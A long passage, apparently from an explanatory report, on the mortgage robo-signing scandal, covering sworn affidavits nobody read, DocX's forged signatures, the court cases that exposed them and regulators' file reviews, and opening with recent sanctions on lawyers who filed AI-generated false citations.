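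Neither the order nor the Third Circuit's own first majority opinion on the problem, issued in March 2026, cites *Taylor*. In that opinion, *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, Chung (2026) reprimanded Daniel Pallen for filing AI-generated summaries of eight agency decisions, which a non-lawyer had given him. Seven summaries were full of errors, and the eighth described a decision that did not exist. When the government listed the mistakes, Pallen called them "immaterial" without looking up a single decision.

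The majority disciplined him for incompetence and left open whether he had also broken the appeals court's own rules on signing briefs. It declined to find that he had breached his duty of candor, which forbids knowingly false statements, because it was debatable whether a lawyer who had not read the decisions knew that the summaries were false. A signer is safer under such a rule if he does not check what he signs. The duty of reasonable inquiry removes this advantage by making the failure to check an offense in itself. Judge Roth, who dissented in part, would have found a breach of candor and imposed a heavier penalty.

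*Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026) involved a longer chain of people. A law clerk at a New York firm researched a motion with AI tools. Yen-Yi Anderson, the senior lawyer, asked the clerk to double-check the citations and accepted her assurance that she had. Jeffrey Goldin, the local lawyer in Pennsylvania, signed the motion without reading the cases. It contained at least eight false citations. Anderson argued that she was entitled to trust her clerk. Beth Cottrell at Chase had trusted her staff in much the same way. Kearney ruled that both lawyers had broken Rule 11, and that the duty applies "regardless of workflow, staffing model, or internal delegation."

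This is stricter than *Taylor*, which usually lets lawyers rely on a client's records. The difference is reasonable, because a lawyer often has no independent way to check a client's facts but can always read a published case.

Anderson had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service provider, and Goldin had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Goldin had also arranged to receive future filings from Anderson's firm at least 48 hours before the deadline, with copies of every authority cited. This gives him the time and material to review them properly.

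Other courts have also held each signer responsible when several lawyers signed. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with unchecked AI citations had violated Rule 11. Courts have relied on existing rules in such cases. Duane Morris describes a 2025 case in which a bankruptcy court applied Rule 9011, the rule Doyle broke, to AI-invented citations. The Fifth Circuit (2026) said it had considered a special rule for generative AI and concluded that the existing rules were enough.

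It is less clear that the penalties deter anyone. In February 2025 a federal judge in Philadelphia found in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations* (2025) that a lawyer named Raja Rajan had "substituted technology for his own professional judgment." The judge fined him $2,500 and ordered him to take a course. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026) reports that he was fined again in April 2026. One repeat offender proves little about lawyers in general, but judges have been imposing harsher penalties. In June 2026 a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a fee dispute and barred two of them from her district for two years, the law firm Steptoe reports.

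Both sides in that dispute had filed invented citations, so neither was in a good position to expose the other. Opposing lawyers can miss many errors even when their own work is sound. In *Lifetime Well*, they flagged one false quotation, and the judge's staff found the rest.

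## DocX: workers signing in other people's names

Jeffrey Stephan at GMAC and Beth Cottrell at Chase swore to facts they did not know, but they signed their own names. At DocX, a subsidiary of LPS in Alpharetta, Georgia, other employees and temporary workers often signed in place of the person named on the document, and notaries then certified that the named person had signed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2013), which LPS accepted as true in a deal to avoid prosecution, DocX filed well over a million such documents between 2003 and 2009.

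### What DocX sold

Lorraine Brown founded DocX in Ohio in the 1990s and ran it until 2009. Fidelity National Financial bought it in 2005 for about $6 million, and it passed to LPS when LPS became a separate company in 2008.

County recorders' offices keep the public records of who owns land and who has a claim on it, and each office has its own filing rules and fees. DocX kept a database of these rules. A servicer could pay to consult it, or pay DocX about $5 to $15 to prepare, sign, notarize and record a document.

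Most of the documents were lien releases, which record that a borrower has paid off a mortgage. A false signature on a release may complicate a later sale, but it does not cause anyone to lose their house. DocX also produced mortgage assignments, typically because a servicer's lawyer needed one during a foreclosure, and this work grew sharply from 2008 to 2009. Courts later relied on many of the assignments, and on affidavits stating that a note or an assignment was lost.

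Servicers passed formal resolutions that allowed particular DocX employees, called "Authorized Signers," to sign for them. Brown told clients that DocX had rigorous quality control, but the price suggests that no one could have checked much. If a clerk cost $20 an hour, a $5 fee would have paid for fifteen minutes of work, including drafting and filing, and left no profit.

### At the signing tables

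From 2003, Brown and other managers told the Authorized Signers to let other people sign for them. Under a program called "Facsimile Signature," DocX trained new signers to imitate the authorized signatures and tested them before they could start. The new signers worked with samples of the real signatures taped to their tables.

Brown also hired temporary workers, who were much cheaper. Some of them signed thousands of documents a day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Admits Role* (2012). A worker who signed 2,000 in an eight-hour day would have had about 14 seconds for each, compared with Stephan's 72, and could not have read a page in that time.

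DocX took in about $60 million from 2003 to 2009. If all of that had come from document fees, DocX would have handled 4 million to 12 million documents. Some of the money came from the database, so the real number was probably lower. Still, either many DocX documents carried genuine signatures or the estimate of a million false ones is too low. The U.S. Department of Justice said it did not know the exact number.

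Some employees told managers they worried the practice was illegal. In early 2009 Brown introduced a policy called "Surrogate Signing," with forms on which an Authorized Signer supposedly delegated signing to a colleague. The forms, like similar ones from 2003, were meant to placate the workers. They did not make the practice honest, because the servicers had authorized particular people and did not know that anyone else was signing. Even a valid delegation would not have entitled a notary to certify that the Authorized Signer had signed when someone else had. Brown later agreed to a plea deal in Missouri over documents signed under the policy.

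### Linda Green's signatures

The most famous name on these documents was Linda Green. Lynn Szymoniak, a Florida lawyer who had worked as a fraud investigator, was facing foreclosure in 2008 when she received documents from her bank that she believed were fake. Green had signed them as a bank vice president, according to the Homes in Stockton blog post *Some of Lynn Szymoniak's Millions May Belong to Someone Else*. Szymoniak then compared the signatures on other people's mortgage papers in public records. ProPublica's *Four Whistleblowers Who Sounded the Alarm on Banks' Mortgage Shenanigans* recounts that Green appeared to be a vice president of 20 banks and that her signature varied across thousands of documents.

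The 20 job titles are weak evidence of wrongdoing, because mortgage companies often gave outsiders such titles so that they could sign, as MERS did with Stephan. The varying handwriting was stronger evidence, because it suggested that several people were signing as Linda Green.

A county clerk who received one of these documents would have seen nothing obviously wrong, since it had a signature, a title and a notary's certificate. The problem became visible only when someone compared many of them. In Michigan, county officials came to suspect about 1,000 documents bearing Green's name, according to National Mortgage News' *Former DocX Mortgage Processor Pleads Guilty to Racketeering*.

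LPS's internal auditors visited DocX in mid-2009, but Brown had sent them a false description of how it signed documents. Comparing signatures, as Szymoniak did, might have worked better, because Brown could not change papers that counties had already recorded. In October 2009 a man wrote to LPS's outside auditors, alleging fraud and forgery in documents about his mortgage. When LPS confronted Brown, she denied knowing about the practice and blamed two "rogue" employees. LPS fired her soon afterward and closed DocX in early 2010.

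Szymoniak sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep part of what it recovers. The Week's *The foreclosure victim who scored an $18 million settlement* reports that five banks settled for $95 million in 2012 and that she received $18 million, or about 19 percent. The suit sought to recover the government's losses, not homeowners' losses. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Mortgage Whistleblower Stands Alone as U.S. Wont Join Lawsuit* reports that in 2014 the government declined to join her claims against other banks, including Deutsche Bank and HSBC.

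### From not reading to not signing

Thomas Cox was at least able to trace Stephan's signature to the person who had signed. A homeowner's lawyer who tracked down the person named on a DocX document might have found someone who had never seen it, and would have had trouble identifying the worker who signed it. A signature can make someone accountable for a document even when nobody has read it, but DocX's practice removed that accountability.

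Signing documents without reading them could lead to having other people sign them. An authorized signer who does not read the documents catches no errors, so a substitute does no worse, and a temporary worker costs less. The recorder's office accepts the paper as long as it has the right name and a notary's certificate. The law still forbids the substitution, but a manager who already tolerates unread signatures has lost the practical reason for insisting on the authorized person.

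This may not be how it happened at DocX, because the Justice Department's account begins in 2003, when workers were already imitating signatures. People who sign documents without reading them also do not always let others sign for them, since Stephan kept signing for himself despite his workload. DocX had a stronger motive, because it charged by the document and cheaper signers raised its profit.

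### The Wilson affidavit

A Louisiana bankruptcy case, *In re Wilson*, makes it harder to accept that DocX was an exception within LPS, though LPS could point out that DocX brought in less than 1 percent of the company's revenue and that Brown had hidden what it did. Dory Goebel, the LPS employee in that case, signed her own name, but the judge called her affidavit a "sham."

Ron and LaRhonda Wilson filed for bankruptcy in September 2007 and kept up their new mortgage payments, but their servicer, Option One, twice asked the court for permission to foreclose. With the second request, it filed an affidavit in which Goebel, as an "assistant secretary" of Option One, swore that the Wilsons had missed their payments from November through February. In April 2008 the Wilsons brought receipts to court for every month from October through March.

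HousingWire's *Tech snafu, improper foreclosure affidavit* explains how the error arose. LPS's bankruptcy system for the loan did not start running until two months after the Wilsons filed, so the October payment was credited to an installment from June. From then on, the computer treated the couple as behind on their payments. Option One's law firm also held payments that had not been entered in the system, and Goebel had no way to check for those.

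Goebel set aside two hours a day to sign about 30 documents, or four minutes for each. She estimated that each one took her five to ten minutes, though like Stephan, she probably overestimated. She did look at the payments recorded in the computer, but she admitted that she would have signed even if she had known about the missing payments, because the law firm had asked her to. Her approval was therefore nominal on the main question of whether the Wilsons had paid.

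LPS argued that the law firm had known about the payments and misused its system, and that Goebel had not meant to deceive anyone. That may well be true of Goebel, whom Judge Elizabeth Magner described as an "earnest young woman" with no training in banking or lending. The defense is weaker for LPS, whose officers signed 1,000 documents a day for Option One and other clients. LPS had also portrayed its role as largely passive, but Option One said that LPS managed every task in a bankruptcy and consulted the client only when it could not resolve something itself, according to Naked Capitalism's *Louisiana Bankruptcy Court Ruling Confirms Claims Made Against Lender Processing Services* (2011).

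In April 2011 Magner ruled that LPS was liable for sanctions, but she never held the hearing to set them. She had concluded that the conduct called for criminal contempt penalties, which a bankruptcy judge cannot impose. Feldman (2012, *In the Matter of Ron and LaRhonda Wilson*) moved the question of sanctions to the federal district court in July 2012, more than four years after Option One filed the affidavit.

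### Who was punished

LPS did not accept Brown's story about two rogue employees, which would have limited the blame to low-level staff, and prosecutors pursued Brown herself. In November 2012 she pleaded guilty in federal court to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. A judge sentenced her to five years in prison, the maximum for that charge, and fined her $15,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years* (2013). She also admitted lying to the FBI when she denied knowing about the surrogate signers.

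A Michigan judge sentenced DocX's former president to between 40 months and 20 years for racketeering, according to WFNT's *Fmr Mortgage Processor President to Serve 40 Months to 20 Years* (2013). In Missouri, she agreed to plead guilty to forgery, perjury and making a false declaration, with a sentence of two to three years, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Former DocX President Faces Jail Time in Robo-Signing Probe* (2012). Her total prison time may be less than the sum of these terms, because sentences from different courts can run at the same time.

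The federal announcements describe what the temporary workers and notaries at DocX did but name only Brown as a defendant. This seems a fair division of blame. Workers who had passed a test in copying signatures must have known they were signing as someone else, but Brown had designed the system and given them forms that made this look authorized.

Prosecutors had less success against anyone above Brown. LPS fired her immediate supervisor, partly for failing to supervise her, but the U.S. Department of Justice (2013) said in its agreement with the company that Brown and others had concealed the misconduct from senior management. LPS stood to benefit from this account, although Brown's guilty plea supports it. MortgageOrb's *Former LPS Exec Gets Five Years For Mortgage Fraud Scheme* calls her case one of the few criminal prosecutions of a top mortgage executive after the housing crisis.

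Missouri had charged DocX over 68 lien releases that the people named on them had allegedly not signed. It dropped the charges in August 2012 in return for $2 million from LPS and help with the case against Brown, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Missouri Dismisses Criminal Charges Against LPS in $2 Million Settlement* (2012). In January 2013 LPS settled with 45 states and the District of Columbia for $120 million, according to the South Dakota Attorney General's *Attorney General Jackley Announces $120 Million Multi-State Settlement with Lender Processing Services* (2013). The federal agreement followed two weeks later and cost LPS another $35 million.

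By then LPS had paid more than $160 million to state and federal authorities over DocX, about four times the $41 million that DocX had taken in since its sale in 2005. The company had also properly re-signed about 30,000 mortgage assignments. The federal agreement did not protect individuals from prosecution. The U.S. Department of Justice gave LPS credit for voluntarily disclosing the misconduct, even though a whistleblower had already reported it to the government.

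In November 2011, a Nevada grand jury indicted two title officers, Gary Trafford and Gerri Sheppard, on more than 600 charges. According to the Associated Press's *2 indicted in Vegas foreclosure robo-signing case*, the indictment accused them of telling employees to forge the officers' names on foreclosure papers and then notarize the forgeries. The papers were notices of default, which begin a foreclosure in Nevada. Prosecutors said that forging the signatures locally allowed the office to file the notices the same day.

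Tracy Lawrence, a notary who worked there, told the grand jury about the signing. Another notary had refused to sign and notarize documents, but he notarized blank ones and let someone else add a title officer's name. He didn't write the false name himself, but the papers still went out with his certificate. Lawrence saw little difference between the two practices, according to This Is Reno's opinion piece *Citations suggest Nevada law permissive on robo signing* (2012).

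Lawrence pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor, notarizing the signature of someone who was not present, for which she faced up to a year in jail and a $2,000 fine. She died by suicide on the day she was due to be sentenced. A week later the state charged three more notaries with one gross misdemeanor each, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Three more Nevada notaries charged in foreclosure fraud case*.

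Judge Carolyn Ellsworth later dismissed the indictment of Trafford and Sheppard. The ABA Journal's *Prosecutorial misconduct allegations get huge 'robo-signing' case dismissed* reports Trafford's lawyer as saying that Ellsworth found the whole indictment tainted by an improper definition of forgery. The defense also accused prosecutors of bullying Lawrence into pleading guilty. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Charges in Las Vegas robo-signing scheme dropped* reports that Ellsworth left the state free to seek a new indictment on the felonies but not on the notary charges. Nevada settled its civil case against LPS in 2014 for about $5.5 million plus legal costs, and LPS agreed to review the documents it had signed there from 2008 through 2010.

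## How the practice was discovered, from 2006 to 2010

Most Americans first heard of robo-signing in fall 2010. More than four years earlier, a Florida judge had found that GMAC submitted false sworn testimony, and the company's lawyers had responded with written rules against most of the practices Jeffrey Stephan later described.

### A sanction in Jacksonville

The 2006 case concerned a loan to Robert and Lillian Jackson that GMAC serviced for TCIF REO2. Margie Kwiatanowski signed two affidavits against the Jacksons. She was a "limited signing officer" at GMAC, as Stephan later was, and she swore that she had personal knowledge of every mortgage the plaintiff held, had examined the loan documents, and had found each allegation in the complaint correct.

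James Kowalski, the Jacksons' lawyer, questioned Kwiatanowski in Pennsylvania on January 31, 2006. She had looked at only one page in GMAC's computer, the "foreclosure work screen," which showed the total debt. She had not read the complaint, the note, the mortgage or the payment history. She left signed affidavits in a folder for a notary elsewhere in the building. Excerpts from the transcript are among the exhibits Cox later gave Congress.

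The records she skipped raised doubts about whether the Jacksons had defaulted. Her affidavit implied that they had missed their payments for December 2003 through February 2004. Kowalski said they had canceled checks showing that GMAC had cashed payments on January 5 and February 14, 2004, and GMAC's log recorded a dispute over how it had applied their payments. Kwiatanowski replied that other departments handled such disputes. GMAC could put a hold on a disputed loan to keep it out of foreclosure, so she had some reason to assume that a file reaching her had no unresolved dispute. But her screen would not show one, and she did not know whether anyone checked the other departments' conclusions.

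Kowalski asked the judge to dismiss the foreclosure as a fraud on the court. In an order dated May 1, 2006, the judge declined to do so but found that GMAC had submitted false testimony and that Kwiatanowski had been following the company's procedures. The judge struck the affidavits, ordered the plaintiff to pay for the deposition, and required written confirmation that GMAC had changed its practices.

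GMAC's legal staff answered in June with a one-page directive. "We cannot afford anything less than full accuracy," the lawyers wrote. The directive required signers to read and understand every document, sign only in front of the notary, and check the facts independently before verifying a court pleading.

James Barden, an in-house lawyer, certified that the directive had gone to the lawyers in GMAC's business units, who were to pass it on to the signers. He did not certify that any signer had received it, or that anyone would check whether the signers obeyed. He also called it "a reaffirmation of existing procedures," although the plaintiff's lawyer had told the judge that GMAC was correcting them. The directive didn't mention staffing, which was the expensive part. At ten minutes a document, GMAC would have needed more than eight people to do what Stephan was doing alone by 2010.

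The practice continued. Cox believes the directive was a deception from the start. It may instead never have been passed on beyond the business units' lawyers, since Stephan learned the job without written instructions. But Kwiatanowski, who became head of the document signing department and Stephan's supervisor in 2008, knew firsthand what a court had objected to.

In August 2010, GMAC told a federal court in Maine that the importance of the 2006 order was "significantly overstated" because it applied only to loans in Florida. The order was even narrower, covering only one plaintiff's Florida loans. But GMAC had addressed its directive to signers throughout the company, so it already knew the rules applied everywhere.

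Fannie Mae, which later sued Nicolle Bradbury in Maine, received a similar warning in the same month as the Jacksonville order. A shareholder had told the company in December 2003 that its Florida lawyers might be abusing the foreclosure process, and it hired an outside firm to investigate. The firm concluded that foreclosure attorneys were "routinely filing false pleadings and affidavits," according to CNNMoney's *Fannie Mae ignored foreclosure abuses* (2011). The inspector general of Fannie Mae's regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, dates the firm's report to May 2006. The report also faulted Fannie Mae for not overseeing the quality of its lawyers' work, and five years later Fannie Mae had still not acted on the recommendations (FHFA-OIG, 2011).

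### Two warnings in bankruptcy court

In fall 2008, two judges in the same Florida bankruptcy district dealt with servicers whose employees had sworn to things they had not checked. In the first case, *In re Granda*, GMAC applied for $6,039.55 that a bankruptcy trustee had deposited with the court, and William Maguire, a senior vice president, swore that the company was entitled to it. But a foreclosure sale had already paid off the whole debt and left a surplus for the borrower. Bankruptcy Judge Robert Mark explained in *Order Discharging Order to Show Cause* that the court noticed the problem because the borrower had applied for the same money.

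Before Maguire signed, GMAC's staff had confirmed only that the company once serviced a loan to this borrower. They had not checked whether the borrower still owed anything. GMAC's lawyer argued that the affidavit was not false, because Maguire had sworn "to the best of my knowledge and belief." Mark accepted that Maguire had not lied intentionally, but he thought a belief should be based on some inquiry.

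The US trustee's office wanted an independent auditor to review GMAC's past applications across the country. Mark thought this too burdensome because there was "no evidence that the problem in this case was widespread," although an audit was the obvious way to get such evidence. He instead accepted GMAC's promise to recheck two years of its own applications in his district and to research each future one properly. He imposed no sanctions and did not mention the Jacksonville ruling. The new procedure covered only claims for unclaimed funds, so it did not affect the team that signed foreclosure affidavits.

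In the second case, *In re Haque*, Wells Fargo asked for permission to foreclose on a bankrupt borrower, and nobody objected. Judge John Olson writes in *Order Granting Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.'s Motion for Relief from Stay* that he read the supporting affidavit anyway and noticed a charge of $2,114.10 for "penalty interest." The loan allowed that charge only if the borrower paid it off early, but this borrower was in default. The Florida Default Law Group had prepared the affidavit, and a Wells Fargo employee had signed it without reviewing it.

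Olson could catch this error because the charge had an absurd label. If someone had added the same $2,114.10 to the interest or the escrow balance, he would have had no reason to question it.

He gave the bank and the firm almost three months to explain. The firm's witness did not know who had prepared the affidavit, and said that "less than 50" others contained the same charge. Neither company had properly investigated, and Olson summed up their attitude as "no harm, no foul." He therefore assumed 45 false affidavits, multiplied by $2,114.10, and fined the two companies $95,130.45. (The correct product is $95,134.50.)

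Olson's response was far more forceful than Mark's. He made the firm pay for not knowing how many affidavits were false by choosing a number near the top of its vague estimate. But this did not stop Wells Fargo's employees from signing documents they had not checked. Herman John Kennerty, who worked for the bank, testified in May 2010 that he checked only the dates.

### From a deposition to a national freeze

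In July 2009 Kowalski described these practices to a Florida Supreme Court task force on foreclosures. The following year he told Congress that his testimony was the same because the industry had not changed. He said that in more than seven years he had never taken or read a signer's deposition in which the affidavit proved wholly truthful. In one case, where the borrowers were not behind on their payments, a signer questioned in 2003 conceded that she would not have signed if her employer had let her see the loan's full history.

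On December 10, 2009, lawyers for a Florida homeowner questioned Stephan. Carol Asbury, another Florida lawyer, posted the transcript on her website under the label "Affidavit Slave." Stephan testified again in New Jersey in early 2010, as he said in a Maine District Court deposition that June, but GMAC kept filing his affidavits.

The Maine case began with a small debt. Bradbury had bought her house for $75,000 and stopped paying about two years before the scandal broke, according to RealClearMarkets' *From a Maine House, a National Foreclosure Freeze* (2010). The trial court held her liable on January 27, 2010. ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered 'Robo-Signer,' Halting Foreclosures in 23 States* recounts that Thomas Cox became suspicious when he came across several documents signed by Stephan, and that he asked Geoffrey Lewis, another volunteer lawyer, for help.

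GMAC's lawyer, Julia Pitney, saw a risk before the deposition. On June 4 she told Cox to limit his questions to the amount Bradbury owed, the only issue still open. She then asked him to agree not to use the testimony in other cases. Cox refused on June 6, and the next day he questioned Stephan at length about how he signed documents.

Mother Jones reports that Cox sent the transcript to an email list of the National Association of Consumer Advocates, a lawyers' group that he and Kowalski both belonged to. On June 15 Matthew Weidner, a Florida lawyer, posted it on his blog and called Stephan the "New Robo Signer."

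GMAC replaced its lawyers on June 22, and three days later the new ones asked the court to stop Cox from sharing the transcript or using it in his other cases against GMAC, and to make him pay for the motion. The company said the publicity had embarrassed and intimidated its employees. It also complained that Cox wanted the testimony for other cases, and he had in fact told Pitney so in advance. Cox answered on July 2 that a party may share what it learns in a lawsuit unless a court orders otherwise.

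He also pointed out that GMAC was suing over the less prominent transcript. Of the first 30 Google results for Stephan and GMAC, he counted five that referred to the June deposition, and most of the others concerned the December one. So the Maine testimony was not the first to become public or the most widely read that summer. It had more effect partly because Cox used it to ask a judge for penalties and could show that a Florida court had already sanctioned GMAC for the same thing.

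GMAC continued its foreclosure work after the deposition. On June 16, nine days later, it filed a brief in another Maine case without correcting the Stephan affidavit it relied on. It later explained that Stephan still had time to correct his deposition transcript. On July 25 Stephan certified that GMAC owned a loan, but that November Freddie Mac's website listed Freddie Mac as the owner. On August 10 GMAC conceded that the affidavit in the other Maine case was flawed, but it called the flaws procedural and supplied a replacement.

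GMAC told Freddie Mac about the problem on August 25, eleven weeks after the deposition, according to a Washington Post report that Cox attached to his testimony. Cox says GMAC also told Fannie Mae then, but Fannie Mae would not discuss the timing. Freddie Mac stopped evictions on September 1. On September 14, the Florida Default Law Group, the firm that Olson had fined, began filing notices about GMAC affidavits in its Florida cases, according to an email quoted by the blog Naked Capitalism.

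On September 17, GMAC halted evictions and sales of foreclosed homes in 23 states. Bloomberg reported on the leaked memo on September 20. Buck records that GMAC's parent company, Ally, issued a press release on September 24 about a "procedural error" in some affidavits. On October 12, Ally announced that it had so far found no inappropriate foreclosures. By then JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had announced their own pauses, according to the Portland Press Herald. By late October every state attorney general was investigating.

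Pew Charitable Trusts' *Maine law set foreclosure crisis in motion* (2010) credits the Maine court's decision with setting off the bank freezes. The decision came out on September 24, a week after GMAC's halt, so it may have influenced the other banks but not GMAC. If the Maine case influenced GMAC, it did so through the deposition and the threat of a ruling.

### Bad faith, but no contempt

In the September 24 decision, Judge Keith Powers refused to suppress the transcript. He held that corporate embarrassment was not a good enough reason, and that the December deposition would stay online whatever he ordered.

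Powers also withdrew his January ruling against Bradbury, because of omissions in GMAC's filings rather than because of Stephan. Maine's highest court required a lender's statement of facts to include certain details, and GMAC's lawyers had twice left out the street address of the house. They had also failed to show that Bradbury received a proper notice of default. The new affidavit GMAC offered to replace Stephan's did not fix these omissions.

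Powers dealt with Stephan's affidavit separately, under a rule on summary judgment papers submitted in bad faith. GMAC argued that the rule was meant for deliberate deceit about important facts, and that the important facts in this affidavit were true. Powers found bad faith because GMAC had kept the practice going after it was sanctioned in Jacksonville, Florida, in 2006. After that sanction, GMAC could no longer excuse the practice as an isolated mistake.

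Powers ordered Fannie Mae, as the plaintiff, to pay for Stephan's deposition and the motion about his affidavit, and later set the amount at $23,779.36. He thought this was enough and declined to consider contempt of court, which could have brought further penalties. Fannie Mae then asked him to dismiss its case in a way that left it free to sue again, and he agreed.

Bradbury appealed the trial judge's decision not to find contempt. In 2011 Maine's highest court called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice" but upheld the sanction by a vote of five to one. Justice Gorman wrote for the majority that the trial judge was entitled to choose the penalty and could have imposed a much heavier one. She added that no court in the country had ever found anyone in contempt under this rule or its federal counterpart, which dates from 1937. The first reason is stronger, because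 no court would ever use the penalty if each waited for another to go first.

In his dissent, Levy wrote that Powers should at least have held a hearing before ruling out contempt. Careless or dishonest signers can easily produce affidavits that look trustworthy, so courts depend on the good faith of the companies that file them. He feared that the rule on lawyers' signatures would become a "dead letter" if a flagrant violation cost no more than the other side's expenses. Since Stephan had signed thousands of documents a month, Levy thought any contempt penalty should be large enough to deter the same conduct in other cases.

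The $23,779.36 comes to about $3 for each of the 8,000 documents that Stephan signed in a typical month of 2010. Properly checking a single day's documents would have cost GMAC several extra salaries. The 2006 sanction had also been limited to the homeowners' costs, and GMAC had continued the practice. But a trial judge hearing a case about one $75,000 loan is badly placed to set a penalty for a national company, and by the time of the appeal GMAC had suspended many foreclosures and faced investigations across the country.

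### Why it took an opponent

People inside the industry knew about robo-signing. Kwiatanowski and GMAC's legal staff were aware of it in 2006, and Fannie Mae had a written report, but they had little to gain from stopping it. Slower signing would have cost GMAC money and delayed Fannie Mae's foreclosures. Outside lawyers risked losing work, because from 2004 a software company ranked them by speed in its "Attorney Performance Report." Kowalski says the report marked firms green, yellow or red, and that red firms received less and less business.

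A homeowner's lawyer had the opposite incentive, because discrediting the affidavit could save the house. The homeowner could also supply evidence from outside the servicer's database, such as the Jacksons' canceled checks.

The right to question the signer under oath was just as important. Nobody else had asked Stephan what he read before he signed, and he answered openly. Federal inspectors could not get such answers after the scandal broke. In December 2010 the Justice Department served formal demands for testimony on Ally and 18 of its employees, but according to Buck, the employees' lawyers invoked the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Stephan had been more forthcoming, perhaps partly because he testified before anyone was talking about prosecution.

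Opponents could also share what they learned. A lawyer who read Stephan's deposition could challenge his affidavits in any state, and the next judge could no longer treat the problem as a local mistake, as Mark had. Sharing it also alerted the authorities. Fannie Mae's regulator did not schedule a thorough examination of foreclosure problems until after news stories appeared in August 2010, according to an inspector general's report quoted in beSpacific's *Audit Report*.

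Olson's discovery in *Haque* is a partial exception because it shows that a judge can sometimes spot an error without help. But he learned how the affidavit was produced only by calling a hearing and demanding an explanation, much as an opposing lawyer would.

However, Cox estimated that fewer than 6 percent of the Maine homeowners who needed a lawyer could get one, and that servicers lost more than 75 percent of the motions his side contested. Even if the lawyers chose cases with visible defects, these estimates suggest why servicers tolerated the losses. If six out of 100 homeowners who needed a lawyer got one, the servicer would lose four or five motions. If it won all the uncontested cases, it would still succeed about 95 times.

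A servicer could also withdraw a motion when a lawyer challenged it. In one Maine case, Cox found that JPMorgan Chase claimed to have transferred a loan in 2009 to a trust that had stopped accepting loans in 2005. Chase had already admitted in a New York bankruptcy case that it had invented the same kind of transfer. Chase withdrew its motion when Cox confronted it. This protected the homeowner for the moment, but no judge ruled on the claim, so the next homeowner's lawyer would have had to find the problem again.

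Discovery therefore depended heavily on luck. Bangor Daily News' *Maine's foreclosures* (2010) treated it as chance that a volunteer, Cox, took Bradbury's case. Cox had also spent years foreclosing for banks, so he knew what a proper affidavit required. He told Congress in December 2010 that he could not have exposed GMAC without the legal aid program's support, and that the program's funding would run out in about six months.

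## How many foreclosures were wrong

In September 2010 Ally, GMAC's parent company, admitted that employees had sworn to information they did not personally know and had sometimes signed without a notary. According to a news story reposted as *Ally Says GMAC Mortgage Mishandled Affidavits on Foreclosures* (2010), a spokeswoman called this defect "technical," and the company denied that its filings made any false claims about home loans.

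Thomas Marano, who ran Ally's mortgage operations, testified at a U.S. House hearing that November. Thomas Cox said Marano described a perfect record of outcomes. To Cox, it was as if the servicers and the homeowners' lawyers lived on different planets.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The banks maintained that every borrower had stopped paying. Even if that was true, an oath was false if the signer did not know what she swore to, whether or not the figures were right. The amount owed could also be wrong. And some foreclosures could still be illegal, because federal law protects people in bankruptcy and many people on active military duty even when they are months behind.

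By the end of 2010 there was little doubt that many of the oaths were false. It was much harder to find out how often the servicers had the amount owed wrong or took a house they should not have.

### What examiners found in 2,800 files

Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and other federal agencies visited 14 large servicers in the last quarter of 2010. The OCC (2010) testified that its examiners would sample individual loan files to test whether the banks' self-assessments were valid.

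The examiners read about 2,800 foreclosure files, or about 200 for each of the 14 servicers. The servicers had about 4.3 million borrowers in some stage of foreclosure in 2009 and 2010, so the examiners saw roughly one case in 1,500. They picked some files because the borrower had complained or because the area had many foreclosures, and chose the rest by their own judgment. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledged that they could not tell from such a sample how many foreclosures should have been stopped. The sample probably contained more troubled cases than a random one would have.

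The examiners compared the amounts in affidavits with the servicer's paper file or database. At some servicers the figures did not match. The differences were typically less than $500, and nearly half were to the borrower's disadvantage. Servicers also undercharged fees about as often as they overcharged them, so the errors look more like carelessness than a scheme to overcharge.

But like Stephan, the examiners mostly compared affidavits with the records they came from and did not fully analyze each loan's payment history.

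They also found that the borrowers in these files were seriously behind on their payments, and that the servicers generally had the original notes and mortgages. In a small number of cases, though, the foreclosure should have stopped because the borrower was protected by military service, had just filed for bankruptcy, or had been approved for a trial loan modification.

This is good evidence for the banks' side. If servicers had often foreclosed on people who were up to date on their payments, some of those people should have turned up in files that examiners chose partly because of complaints. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the examiners relied largely on the servicers' own records. Those records would have shown Ron and LaRhonda Wilson as behind, even though they had receipts for every month in question. The agencies also noted that a file might not show that an employee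 had told a borrower to fall behind to qualify for a modification.

The examiners were much more critical of how the servicers worked. Most servicers had understaffed and poorly trained foreclosure departments. Some law firms had signed documents for servicers without authority, or had changed affidavits without telling the servicers. Others had sworn that a promissory note was lost when the servicer still had it. At most servicers, the examiners could not clearly trace the figures in an affidavit to the records they came from.

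### Why auditors and supervisors missed it

All 14 servicers had weak quality control and internal auditing. They had done few audits of their foreclosure work, and those missed the basic failures.

One reason was that servicers left much of the work out of their audits. Several exempted law firms from their vendor-monitoring programs, and some assumed that investors were supervising the firms. The examiners found no evidence that any servicer had audited the signing operations of outside vendors such as DocX. Some servicers relied on the mortgage registry MERS to audit itself.

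An audit of the finished documents would probably not have revealed much. The auditor would have found a real signature, a notary's stamp and figures that usually agreed with the database. OneWest had rechecked its affidavits and found so few errors that it reduced the checking. To discover that signers were not reading the documents, an auditor would have had to watch them work, time them, or ask them what they did, as the homeowners' lawyers had.

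The regulators' report describes the servicers' failings in far more detail than the regulators' own. In it, the regulators promise only to look for ways to identify such risks sooner. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more specific. In *Mortgage Foreclosures* (2011), it urged five regulators to plan continuing oversight of servicers and agree on clear goals, roles and timelines. This suggests that they had not done so before. In May 2012, they signed an agreement on coordinating their examinations.

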